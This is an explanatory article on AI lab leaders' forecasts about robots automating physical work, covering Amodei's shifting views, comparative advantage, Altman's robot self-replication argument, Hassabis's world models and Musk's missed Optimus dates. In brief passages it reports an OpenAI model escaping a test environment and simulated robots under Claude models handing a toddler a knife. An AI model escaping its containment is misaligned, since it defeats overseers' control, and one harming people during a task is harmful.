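# What AI lab leaders have said about automating physical work

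## Why physical work may be automated last, and how Amodei's view has changed

Physical work is paid work that requires moving or handling things or people, such as plumbing, nursing, farming or assembly. Desk work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer. The leaders of the big AI companies have talked a lot about when machines will take over desk work and less about physical work. Four of them have said enough about physical work to compare their views: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI. All four expect machines to do most physical work eventually, but they disagree about how long after desk work that will happen, what limits robots now, and which jobs people will keep.

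For a long time, most people expected manual jobs to be automated before professional ones, since machines had already taken over threshing, weaving and welding. Consistent with that expectation, the jobs most exposed to robots have lost more in wages and employment over the past 50 years than other jobs, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026).

One reason physical work may be automated last is Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people, such as grasping a cup, are hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He argued that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how much work they involve, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it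 evolved recently.

Language models then reversed the expected order of automation. They learn from text, which is abundant online, but there is no comparable archive of what a hand feels when it turns a stuck valve. In March 2026 Anthropic combined a database of the tasks in about 800 US occupations with records of how people use its model, Claude, and found that programmers and customer service staff were the most exposed to AI. Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* (2026) notes that exposed workers tend to be highly educated.

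### Six milestones

Forecasts about robots are hard to compare, because they refer to different events. Six come up again and again:

1. **Demonstration.** A robot performs a task for an audience or a camera, perhaps only once.
2. **Factory production.** A company builds the robot in quantity.
3. **Useful work at the maker's own sites.** In ordinary operation, the robot does tasks that the company would otherwise pay someone to do. Collecting training data does not count.
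4. **Sale to others.** Outside customers buy or rent the robot for their own purposes.
5. **Replacement of an occupation.** Employers stop hiring people for a whole job because robots do it.
6. **Automation of nearly all physical work.**

Decades could separate the top of this list from the bottom, but people often mistake a forecast of a demonstration for a forecast of lost jobs. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei complained that people had misread his forecast about one kind of desk work. He had predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and people took him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He said there are several steps between the two: AI writes all of the code, then does 90% of an engineer's whole job, then all of the job as it exists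 today, and even then the engineers may move up to managing the machines.

The gap is at least as wide for robots. Anthropic estimates that they can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with human workers on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks.

### 2024: an advantage "for a significant time"

Amodei set out his first position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes how the world might look if AI goes well. The essay is about "powerful AI", his term for AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and can do anything a person can do remotely by computer. Powerful AI has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones. Amodei imagines millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and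 calls them together a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to explain what would slow this down. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and more intelligence likewise stops helping once something else runs short. Of the five possible limits he lists, the speed of the outside world matters most for robots. Cells grow at their own rate, hardware takes time to build and test, and experiments often have to run one after another because each depends on the last. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten. The other four limits are missing data (particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them), systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people (including laws and habits), and the laws of physics.

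These limits affect the pace of automation, so they don't show which jobs are safe for human workers. Amodei argues that intelligence gradually finds ways around most of them, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment. He treats only the laws of physics as absolute. Although biology is full of slow experiments, he guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments and hardware design need a minimum number of rounds.

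Amodei does not work through robotics in the same way, and only mentions it in a list of further applications. But the reasoning also applies to robotics. Engineers may have to build, break and redesign a robot hand many times, but only a finite number of times before they have one that works, so the reasoning doesn't imply that a plumber's job is permanently safe.

In the essay's final section, "Work and meaning", Amodei names the physical world as an area where people will probably keep a "relative (or even absolute) advantage for a significant time". He infers that the human economy may continue to make sense "even a little past the ..." at which powerful AI arrives. The two phrases seem to suggest different lengths of time, and he doesn't give a number of years for either. He is more confident that in the long run AI will become so effective and cheap that the advantage no longer applies,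 and society will need another way to organize the economy. He mentions a universal basic income but suspects it would be only a small part of the answer.

### Comparative advantage in numbers

The "relative" advantage in that passage is what economists call comparative advantage. A worker who is worse than others at everything can still gain by doing what they are least bad at. An invented example shows how this protects people and how the protection can end.

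Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or do 2 repairs, while a person can write 1 report or do 1 repair. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 50 reports for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. Say customers want two repairs, and the AI and the person each have an hour. If the AI does both repairs, it has no time left for reports, and the person writes one report. If the person does one of the repairs, the AI does the other in half an hour and writes 50 reports in the remaining time. The customers get the same two repairs and 49 more reports. So the person should do repairs, and can charge a good price for them.

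If the AI could do 100 repairs an hour instead of 2, with nothing else changed, a repair would take it as long as a report, as it does for the person. If the AI did both repairs, it would still have time for 98 reports, and the person's one would make 99. If the person took over one repair, the AI would write 99 reports and the person none, so the total would be the same. The person would have lost their comparative advantage only because the AI got better at physical work, which is why so much of the argument about human work depends on robots.

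In 2024 Amodei accepted this logic for the short term. He expected AI to raise pay at first, because if it does 90% of a job, the person who does the remaining 10% gets far more done. He thought that 10% could expand until it employed almost everyone.

### 2026: "I'm worried it won't buy much"

Fifteen months later, Amodei (2026) took a different tone in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which lists the dangers of powerful AI, including mass unemployment. One of the reasons he discusses for being calm about jobs is that human work will move to the physical world. He welcomes the possibility that this "may buy some time", but writes, "I'm worried it won't buy much".

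He gives two reasons. The first is that machines already do a lot of physical labor, as in manufacturing, or soon will, as in driving. This is true, but those are among the easier kinds of physical work to automate. In Anthropic's own study of robots, driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to current machines, while nursing and general repair are not, because today's robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled surroundings. Engineers arrange factory lines to suit machines, but repairs can involve spaces that no one has arranged that way, such as under a kitchen sink.

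His second and more important reason is that powerful AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them. If so, the pace of robotics so far is a poor guide to how much longer it will take. There is some early support for the claim about control, since general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in a robot-control index, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

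Writing about AI in general elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that new technologies usually leave gaps for people to fill, but he expects AI to close its gaps unusually fast because companies notice a weakness, collect tasks that show it, and train the next model on them, often within months. That is plausible for desk work, but collecting tasks for robots is slow because somebody has to handle real objects or build a good enough simulation of them. The limits he described in 2024, the need for data and the speed of the outside world, apply here too, and he does not say how much of his "some time" they account for.

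He also returns to comparative advantage, with less confidence in it. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, he writes, even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless to trade with them, and human wages may be very low even where people still have something to offer. If the AI in the example above does 50 repairs an hour instead of 100, the person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, because the AI gives up two reports for each repair and the person gives up only one. But the AI could do the person's whole hour of work in 72 seconds. If explaining the job and checking the result takes longer than that, hiring the person wastes time. And if an hour of the AI's time costs $10, including the robot, nobody has a reason to pay the person more than 20 cents for the repair.

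*What will remain for people to do* argues the opposing case, that people will still have work even if AI does every economically useful task more productively. Part of the reason is comparative advantage, and part is that customers will prefer a human for some tasks, or think it morally necessary to have one. The two positions on comparative advantage are closer than they look, because the paper is about whether tasks will remain for people, and Amodei can accept that some will while worrying about how much they will pay.

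In both essays, Amodei expects people to eventually lose their advantage in the physical world. The first says they will keep it for "a significant time", and the second says for some time but probably not long. This difference may partly reflect the essays' purposes, since the first deliberately describes things going right and the second lists risks. The first essay also includes the phrase "a little past the point", so he may have already expected a fairly short delay. He seems to have become more worried that the delay will be short, but it is hard to say by how many years his estimate changed because he never gave a number.

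In May 2025 Amodei told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeats the jobs forecast, which covers only entry-level office jobs, in the January 2026 essay, a few pages before the passage on physical work. That passage gives no date and no basis for applying the one-to-five-year range to electricians or nurses. A nearby sentence could mislead readers because it says powerful AI would be technologically "enough to do most or all jobs". Amodei defines powerful AI as a system without a body, so the claim is hard to apply to physical jobs such as roofing.

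### What he added in interviews

Amodei came closest to giving a schedule in two conversations in February 2026. In one, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether robotics would be solved quickly once the country of geniuses exists, given that a person can learn to operate today's robots remotely and AI models mostly can't. Patel suspected this was because models lack the human ability to learn on the job. Amodei thought models could gain the skill in several ways. A model might train on many video games or simulated robots and generalize from them, or it might learn to control a robot on the spot from the information available to it. Once models have those skills, he expects them to transform both the design and the control of robots. He also expects robotics to earn trillions of dollars, once it has spread through the economy, which he thinks will happen very quickly but not instantly. For the delay,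 he said, "maybe tack on another year or two".

That delay starts when powerful AI arrives, and he was unsure when that would be. In the same interview he put the chance at 90% within ten years, with a 50/50 hunch that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. Adding the delay to that hunch would put the transformation of robotics between early 2028 and early 2031. Amodei did not make this calculation himself, and it does not show when any occupation would disappear. He said robotics would be "revolutionized", which could describe anything from impressive factory production to the end of manual labor.

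The other conversation was with Ross Douthat of the New York Times (StationLM's transcript, *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, 2026). Douthat suggested that the trades might be protected for a while. Amodei agreed that this may be right in the short term, and gave a reason that is missing from the essays, which is that AI creates demand for manual workers. Data centers take a lot of electricians and construction workers to build, although few people to run. More broadly, as AI takes over intellectual work, whatever complements it in the physical world becomes more valuable. He then again limited how long the protection would last, to "maybe just the slightly longer run", because robotics is advancing quickly.

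Douthat also asked whether acting in physical reality is distinctively difficult, which is in effect a question about Moravec's paradox. Amodei thought that steering a robot is more complex than playing a video game but is the same kind of problem, and he pointed out that Claude had helped plan a Mars rover's route. He sees the difficulty in the robot's body and in making sure it does not hurt anyone. He expected the robot's "brain" within the next few years and said that the body and its safety may take longer, but did not say how much longer. That is vaguer than the year or two he gave Patel.

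There is evidence against treating the brain as the easy part. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then acted out through a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. When the same models controlled a robot, they often failed to understand where things were and what was going on, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experiments were built to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to normal use. But the gap between text and robot control is in the brain, not the body, though Amodei could answer, perhaps rightly, that it is a difference in complexity that training will remove.

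Bhamidipaty and colleagues also collected old forecasts about household robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for them was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister promised one for every household by 2020. Unlike those forecasters, Amodei can argue that AI will do much of the engineering. His estimate of a delay of a year or two depends almost entirely on that argument.

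By May 2026 Amodei sounded calmer about jobs in general. Fortune (2026) reports that he had "moderated somewhat" and was describing automation as multiplying what workers produce. The change is smaller than it sounds, because both of his essays use the same reasoning when they describe a stage in which people do ten times as much of the 10% that is left to them. In the January essay he used farming to show how that stage ends, with machines doing nearly everything and farmhands looking for other work. He gave no year for the automation of physical work in the May remarks or the two February conversations.

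### Jack Clark on the trades

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, has been more willing to name occupations. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), recorded in March 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him which part of the economy advanced AI would affect last. Clark guessed the trades, especially the most artisanal work, and named electricians, plumbers and above all gardeners. His reason, which has little to do with Moravec, was that customers want a particular tradesperson for their reputation and taste as well as their skill. He thought customers would always deal with a person, even if AI helps to design the garden. That may protect a sought-after garden designer, but it does much less for someone who unblocks drains, because most customers choose that person by price and same-day availability.

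Clark has also given a date, which Amodei has not. In a lecture printed in *Import AI 458* in May 2026, Clark (2026) predicted that two-legged robots would begin to do useful work in partnership with human tradespeople in April 2028. On the list of milestones, this counts as "useful work", though on real jobs and not only at the maker's own sites. It falls far short of replacing an occupation, and it broadly fits his earlier answer, since tradespeople would still be working alongside the robots.

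## Altman and Hassabis: robots will follow once AI understands the physical world

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been predicting when physical work will be automated since at least March 2021. In an essay that month, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he predicted that within five years computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within a decade they would "do assembly-line work and maybe even become companions", and in the decades after that, do almost everything.

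The five-year forecast ran to March 2026 and was correct. The assembly-line forecast runs to 2031 and is harder to match to one of the milestones. Robot arms were already welding car bodies in 2021, so Altman presumably meant machines that can handle varied work without step-by-step programming. His wording could mean either that a few such robots will do useful work on a line or that assembly work will disappear as an occupation.

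In April 2022, when OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2, Altman wrote on his blog that people had once expected AI to affect physical labor first, then cognitive labor, and creative work last, if ever. He said it now seemed to be happening in "the opposite order". His essay from the previous year had already put legal and medical advice ahead of assembly-line work, so only the early arrival of creative work was new.

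Altman made his best-known forecast about robots in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025. He wrote that AI agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that find new insights would probably follow in 2026, and that 2027 "may" bring robots capable of real-world tasks. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a bold prediction, subject to the "may" and to what the other words mean. The caveat is fair, since a robot vacuum cleaner already does a task in the real world. The forecast is almost certain to come true if a demonstration counts, but 2027 is an ambitious date if the robots have to do useful work in places that nobody has arranged for them.

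At about the same time, Altman spoke to Emily Chang of Bloomberg about humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape and are meant to work in places and with tools designed for people. "I don't think the world has really had the humanoid robots moment yet," he said. Hola reported the remark in May 2025, before the full interview came out in June. He imagined people walking down a street as seven or so robots passed them on errands. That would come well after the first sales to customers, and he did not say in what year. Kanchwala (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Are Coming And They Will Take Over Jobs*, reports that he also expected AI to make some jobs redundant and create others.

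### How robots could build more robots

*The Gentle Singularity* also explains why Altman thinks robots could spread very fast once they work. People would build the first million humanoids "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then run the whole supply chain for making more robots, from digging up and refining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories. Each new batch would join the workforce, so the next could be larger. Some robots would build chip factories and data centers, which would provide more AI.

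Suppose one robot has to work for a year to produce one more robot, counting mining, transport and assembly. A million robots would become two million after a year, four million after two years, and just over a billion after ten. If people instead kept building them at a million a year, there would be only 11 million after ten years. In February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible*, Altman said he could imagine "billions of humanoid robots" mining material and building data centers and power plants. It is hard to see how the world could get that many in a decade or two without robots making more robots.

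The 2021 essay contains an earlier version of the argument, based on cost. Labor is the main expense at many points in a supply chain, so if robots built a house from materials on the site, the house would cost little more than renting the robots. Renting them would cost less if other robots had made them.

Both versions depend heavily on robots doing nearly all the work. If each new robot still needed five weeks of human labor for jobs robots can't do, then in the tenth year of doubling, the robots would be producing 512 million more and would need about 49 million people to help them. Long before then, growth would slow to the rate at which companies could hire and train workers. So the fast doubling starts only when robots can already do almost all the physical work in mining, trucking and manufacturing, which is close to the last milestone for those industries. The argument is little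 help in estimating how long it will take to get there.

Parts could also run short. Humanoid Guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* notes that few suppliers make the precision gears and screws in a humanoid's joints, and that the magnets depend heavily on Chinese processing. Even the first million robots are a long way off, since Tesla missed a target of about 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025. A partial loop would still make robots cheaper, and Altman may be right that the loop will eventually close. He says only that robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off".

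### OpenAI's robotics plans

OpenAI worked on robots before it was known for chatbots. Its robot hand, Dactyl, learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. The company later closed its robotics division because it had too little robot data to train on and thought it could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, faster without robots. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the closure to 2020, while Ticong's (2026) *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* dates it to 2021 or earlier. OpenAI began rebuilding the team in January 2025.

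In May 2026 Altman advertised for engineers to "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society". In the short term the robots would help skilled workers build infrastructure, and in the long term everyone would have a personal robot. The short-term aim resembles Jack Clark's forecast of robots working alongside tradespeople, but Altman, unlike Clark, gave no date. The Decoder wrote that the personal robot was probably many years away and that OpenAI's real interest might be the training data.

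Altman did give a date that July, on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman* reports that he expected robotics to have its equivalent of ChatGPT's release in two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. He meant a moment when ordinary people can try a capable robot. That would take more than a demonstration, but it wouldn't require robots to be widely sold.

In a TIME interview on August 26, Altman said that OpenAI would definitely make humanoids (cited in Mossalgue, *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*). A few days later, on the podcast Sources, he said that it would make robots in other shapes too, and that industrial robots would come before household ones. That autumn he spoke of a demonstration in 2027, with robots on the streets some years later. His nearest date is for the demonstration, which is the easiest milestone,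 and he has not said when robots will replace any occupation.

There was some evidence that OpenAI was working seriously on hardware. Humanoid Guide, citing Forbes, counted 19 open robotics jobs at the company, four of them focused on actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints. Mossalgue describes a job advertisement for someone to help run facilities where operators collect robot data. But OpenAI had announced no prototype, production target or delivery date.

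Then, in November 2026, OpenAI broke up the robotics team and moved its researchers to other groups. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, connects the decision to new thinking about how best to build general-purpose robots, at a time when OpenAI's general models were starting to control them. A separate group for robot intelligence makes less sense if a general model can control a robot, so the reorganization fits Altman's view of the problem. Its effect on the humanoid is less clear, since someone still has to design the motors and hands, and the 2027 demonstration looks less certain than it did in September.

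Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of Altman's statements sound like sales pitches, and that even the sincere ones often read like a teenager's first science fiction novel. It singles out *The Gentle Singularity* for treating AI as all upside. That is a little unfair, because Altman also expects "whole classes of jobs going away" in the essay and calls for work on safety. The suspicion about his motive is reasonable, since OpenAI raises enormous sums on the strength of his predictions, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. A bigger problem is that most of his forecasts are worded too loosely to check easily.

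### Hassabis: a breakthrough in 2027 or so

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has given fewer dates and changed them less. In April 2025 he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that robotics would have a breakthrough moment in the next couple of years, with demonstrations of humanoids or other robots that could really do useful things. That puts the first milestone at about the spring of 2027, since he was forecasting demonstrations of useful robots.

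In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis told Bloomberg that a breakthrough in "physical intelligence" was still about 18 months to two years away. He was talking about a research result, after which companies would still have to turn prototypes into products they could make in quantity. News reports shortened his forecast to robots in 18 to 24 months, which sounds like a product launch. His new range runs from July 2027 to January 2028, a few months later than his earlier forecast. By December 2026, neither deadline had passed.

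He also said that the algorithms needed to become more robust and to learn from less data, because data about the physical world is harder to collect than text. This built on his December 2025 argument that robotics lacked intelligence more than hardware. At Davos, he made an exception for the human hand, whose combination of strength, dexterity and reliability engineers find very hard to match.

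Google DeepMind mostly works on the software. Its Gemini Robotics models, which have reached a second generation, are vision-language-action models, meaning they turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The plan is to build one model that could run on many different robot bodies, which Hassabis has compared to Android, Google's operating system for other companies' phones. In January 2026 the laboratory announced a partnership with Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, now works at Google DeepMind.

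### Why Hassabis counts physical understanding as part of AGI

Hassabis's definition of AGI includes understanding the physical world, so he doesn't treat robotics as just an application to build after the hard part is finished. His standard is the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, and he wants a system with all of its cognitive abilities. People can judge whether a shelf will hold a box or which way a glass will fall. A system that could prove theorems but not make these judgments would be incomplete by his standard, even if nobody ever gave it a body.

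Hassabis doubts that a model can learn everything it needs to know about the physical world from text. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that a lot of what we know about space and mechanics is hard to put into words, so people haven't written it down. An AI needs this knowledge to control a robot, and also to be a useful assistant in glasses that see what the wearer sees.

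His proposed remedy is a world model, an AI model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, generates a scene that a user can move around in, producing each new view as the user acts. DeepMind can put an AI agent called SIMA inside such a scene and give it tasks. The agent's mistakes there don't damage anything real, and Genie can generate new scenes. This could ease the shortage that made OpenAI give up on robots the first time.

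One result that supports this approach surprised Hassabis. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that Google's video generator, Veo, had learned to depict liquids and materials convincingly from videos alone. He would once have expected an AI to need to act in the world, for instance by pushing objects around, before it understood how they behave. But he told Fry that the physics in these models, though it can fool a casual viewer, is still not accurate enough to rely on for robotics. A robot that is slightly wrong about friction can drop a plate. Hassabis said his laboratory was building tests of the models' physics out of simple school experiments, such as balls rolling down tracks.

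### The brain as the missing part

Altman agrees with Hassabis that intelligence is the main obstacle. He said on Sources that it was still the harder problem, and *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports the same view in October. But Amodei thinks the robot's body and its safety may take longer than its brain.

Dwarkesh Patel probably gave the best argument for Altman and Hassabis's view when he pointed out to Amodei that people can learn to operate today's robots remotely. If a person can steer a particular robot through folding laundry, then its arms and cameras are good enough for that task, and the missing part is something to steer it. Developers already use recordings of people operating robots to train them. Mossalgue notes that the robot company Figure trained one of its systems on roughly 500 hours of such recordings.

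The argument is limited because a successful session by remote control shows that a robot's body can do a task, but not that it can do it quickly, all day, for years, at a price an employer would pay. OpenAI's advertisements for actuator engineers suggest that the company knew this. Humanoid Guide cites a McKinsey estimate that actuators can make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Altman and Hassabis may be right that artificial intelligence is what robots need, but their companies sell it and so have an interest in believing this.

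If Altman and Hassabis are right, anything that slows AI development will also delay robots. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* reports that OpenAI slowed parts of its most advanced research and delayed a major training run after one of its models escaped a test environment. Shontell's (2026) *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* reports that Altman also hinted at a pact among AI companies to let safety work catch up. Neither article says whether Altman's dates for robots allow for such slowdowns.

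### Jobs that people may want a person to do

Both men expect some physical work to stay with people even if robots become able to do it, and both have cited nursing. Hassabis told WIRED in June 2025 that he could imagine AI helping with a doctor's diagnosis, or even an AI doctor, but he didn't think people would want a robot nurse, because human empathy is part of the care. That September, Altman told Tucker Carlson he was confident that patients would want a connection with a person, however good the AI or the robot was.

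In *The Gentle Singularity* he argues more generally that people have a lasting advantage over AI because "we are hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. Unlike Moravec's paradox, this argument rests on what customers want, so better robots would not weaken it.

In March 2026, according to Fortune, Altman predicted that there could be more cognitive capacity inside data centers than outside them by late 2028. He doubted that people in many jobs could "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models. In May he changed his mind and became more optimistic about jobs.

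In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei responds to the argument that people will keep jobs that depend on human contact. He doubts this will preserve enough jobs, though he is less sure about this than about physical work. He says companies already use AI widely for customer service, and many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist. He adds that when his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. He accepts that having a person matters for some tasks, but questions whether there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

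His examples are all conversations, so they don't show whether patients would let a robot wash them or help them to the toilet. But they do count against Hassabis's argument from empathy, because some people say they get empathy from a chatbot. A patient may strongly prefer a human nurse, but the hospital or insurer that pays often decides how many to employ. Nurses also lift, fetch and clean, and if robots took over those tasks, a hospital could give its nurses more time with patients or employ fewer nurses.

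Altman's best answer to whether there will be enough work for people is that they will find new things to want from each other. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have "fake jobs", and he hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us. If he is right, the amount of work that calls for a person could grow as machines make everything else cheap. People would still need money to pay one another for that work. In 2021, when he expected AI to do almost everything eventually, Altman proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and sharing the proceeds among all adult citizens.

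## Musk: humanoid robots will do nearly all physical work

Elon Musk goes further than the other three. He expects humanoid robots to do nearly all physical work, and he has put dates on many of the steps. Tesla, the carmaker he runs, is trying to build the robots, which it calls Optimus. When he announced the project in August 2021, he said that physical work would become a choice. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he predicted that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. He said people could still work if they enjoyed it, much as some people grow vegetables they could buy.

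His claims have grown since then. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*, reports his promise that a billion humanoids will outproduce all of humanity within a decade. Musk also promised the people of Austin, Texas, tens of thousands of jobs building the robots, which Phillips sees as a contradiction. Both could be true, since somebody has to build the first robots, though the jobs may not last long if Musk is right.

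At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk said that superintelligence combined with humanoid robots was the only path he could foresee to a good future. According to *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, he added that it could bring a "universal high income". His forecast depends on something like that, because even though robots could make human work unnecessary for producing things, work is optional only for people who have another way to pay for those things.

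### Why he expects so many robots

Musk starts from the idea that labor limits what an economy can produce. Total output is the number of workers multiplied by what each one makes, and the number of workers grows slowly. Ordinary machines raise output per worker, but people have to build them too, which is why Musk called capital equipment "distilled labor" on an earnings call in January 2022. If factories can make robot workers, the number of workers can grow as fast as the number of factories. Musk said he wasn't sure what an economy would mean without a labor shortage.

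The human shape matters because it could let one design do many jobs. Suppose a company spends $10 billion designing a robot and setting up its production. If it sells 10,000 machines that only pick strawberries, that spending adds $1 million to the cost of each. If it sells 10 million humanoids that pick strawberries, stack shelves and make beds, the spending adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

Skills would also be easy to spread. Every new electrician has to train for years, but once one robot has learned to wire a socket, its maker can copy the software to all the others. On Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, which Teslarati covered live, Musk reasoned that Optimus could be five times as productive as a person. Almost all of that comes from longer working hours, since robots don't sleep. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them. A billion robots would then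 do the work of nearly five billion people, and only about 3.6 billion people have jobs today. So the claim about outproducing humanity follows if the robots exist, work at human speed and hardly ever stop.

Those are big conditions, and shortages of things other than labor can also limit production. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Musk said that without a chip plant of its own, Tesla would not have enough AI chips to expand Optimus production. The point about copying is harder to argue with, because software already spreads that way, but copying only improves a robot's software. Even if Tesla sent a million robots a better way to grip a wrench overnight, it would still have to replace worn fingers on each robot individually.

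### Cooks, farmers and surgeons

At the end of October 2025, three weeks before he predicted that work would be optional, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would take over jobs done at a computer "like lightning". He said physical jobs, such as cooking, farming, welding and plumbing, would last much longer, and that AI could make the people who do them more productive.

The two forecasts are compatible, because Musk told Rogan which jobs would go first and told the forum when the process would be largely over. Desk jobs could go within five years while cooks and farmers kept theirs for fifteen, and physical work would still be optional by 2045. His prediction that a billion robots will outproduce humanity within a decade is much harder to reconcile with these forecasts, since it would give cooks until about 2036 at most.

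Surgery doesn't fit this pattern. It is physical work, like cooking, and leaves less room for error, yet Musk has given it the nearest date of any occupation. In April 2025 he wrote on X that robots would surpass the best human surgeons within about five years. That October he told investors that Optimus could do the work of the world's most advanced surgeons, as The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* reports, but he gave no date. On Peter Diamandis's podcast in January 2026, he said it would take three years. His deadline for surgery thus moved up from 2030 to about the start of 2029, while the dates for the robot itself were moving back.

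Surgery probably appeals to Musk because surgeons take more than a decade to train and are in short supply, so the gain from copying their skill would be enormous. But the job needs very precise and reliable hands, which Tesla has found the hardest part of Optimus to make. Even if a robot matched the best surgeons in a test, hospitals and regulators would have to accept it before any surgeon lost a job.

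### The Optimus forecasts

Most of Musk's dated forecasts are about Optimus. Tesla designed its production line in Fremont, California, for a million of the robots a year, and a second factory, in Texas, is eventually supposed to make 10 million a year, a number Musk called aspirational. Both figures are planned capacity, not the number of robots Tesla has made. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate, and it still lists both robot sites as under construction, as April's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) did.

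In October 2026 Tesla announced that production had begun at Fremont and that the line had made its first production-quality robots. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that the accompanying report gave no figures for robots built, orders or revenue, and left the capacity entry for Optimus blank. Tesla's requests to its suppliers may be the best clue to its near-term plans. *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进，马斯克称“量产爬坡史上最难* (胡, 2026) cites media reports that Tesla wanted suppliers to be able to provide parts for 1,000 robots a week by September and 2,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year. Tesla may build far fewer robots than that.

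Musk's accounts of what the robots do have also varied. On January 22, 2026, at Davos, he said that some were doing simple tasks in a Tesla factory. Six days later he told investors that Tesla was not using Optimus in its factories in any material way, and that the robots were there mostly to learn. By the second account, he had been wrong in 2024, when he twice forecast that the robots would be doing useful work by dates that had now passed.

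| Date of statement | Milestone promised | Due date | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Met: a prototype walked on stage in September 2022 |
| January 2022 | A robot that could end labor shortages | None | Has not happened |
| April 2022 | First version in production | 2023 | Missed |
| September 2022 | Orders for a robot costing under $20,000 | September 2025 to September 2027 | No sales reported |
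| April 2024 | Useful tasks in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Possible sales to others | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | Useful robots, in low production, for Tesla's own use | 2025 | Missed: in January 2026 Musk admitted there was no material use |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies | 2026 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built | 2025 | Missed; Tesla published no count |
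| January 2025 | First deliveries to other companies | Second half of 2026 | Postponed to late 2027 |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | End of each year | 2025 missed; in 2026 the line opened only in the autumn |
| October 2025 | Version 3 of the robot shown | First quarter of 2026 | Delayed |
| October 2025 | Start of mass production | End of 2026 | Early production began at Fremont, reported in October 2026 |
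| January 2026 (Davos) | Sales to the public | End of 2027 | Not yet due; Tesla now plans to start with industrial customers |
| April 2026 | A very slow start to production, then simple factory tasks | None for the tasks | Production began; the first robots are for training |
| July 2026 | Production in Texas | About summer 2027 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week at Fremont | October 2027 or later | Not yet due |
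| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | A useful robot made at scale | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

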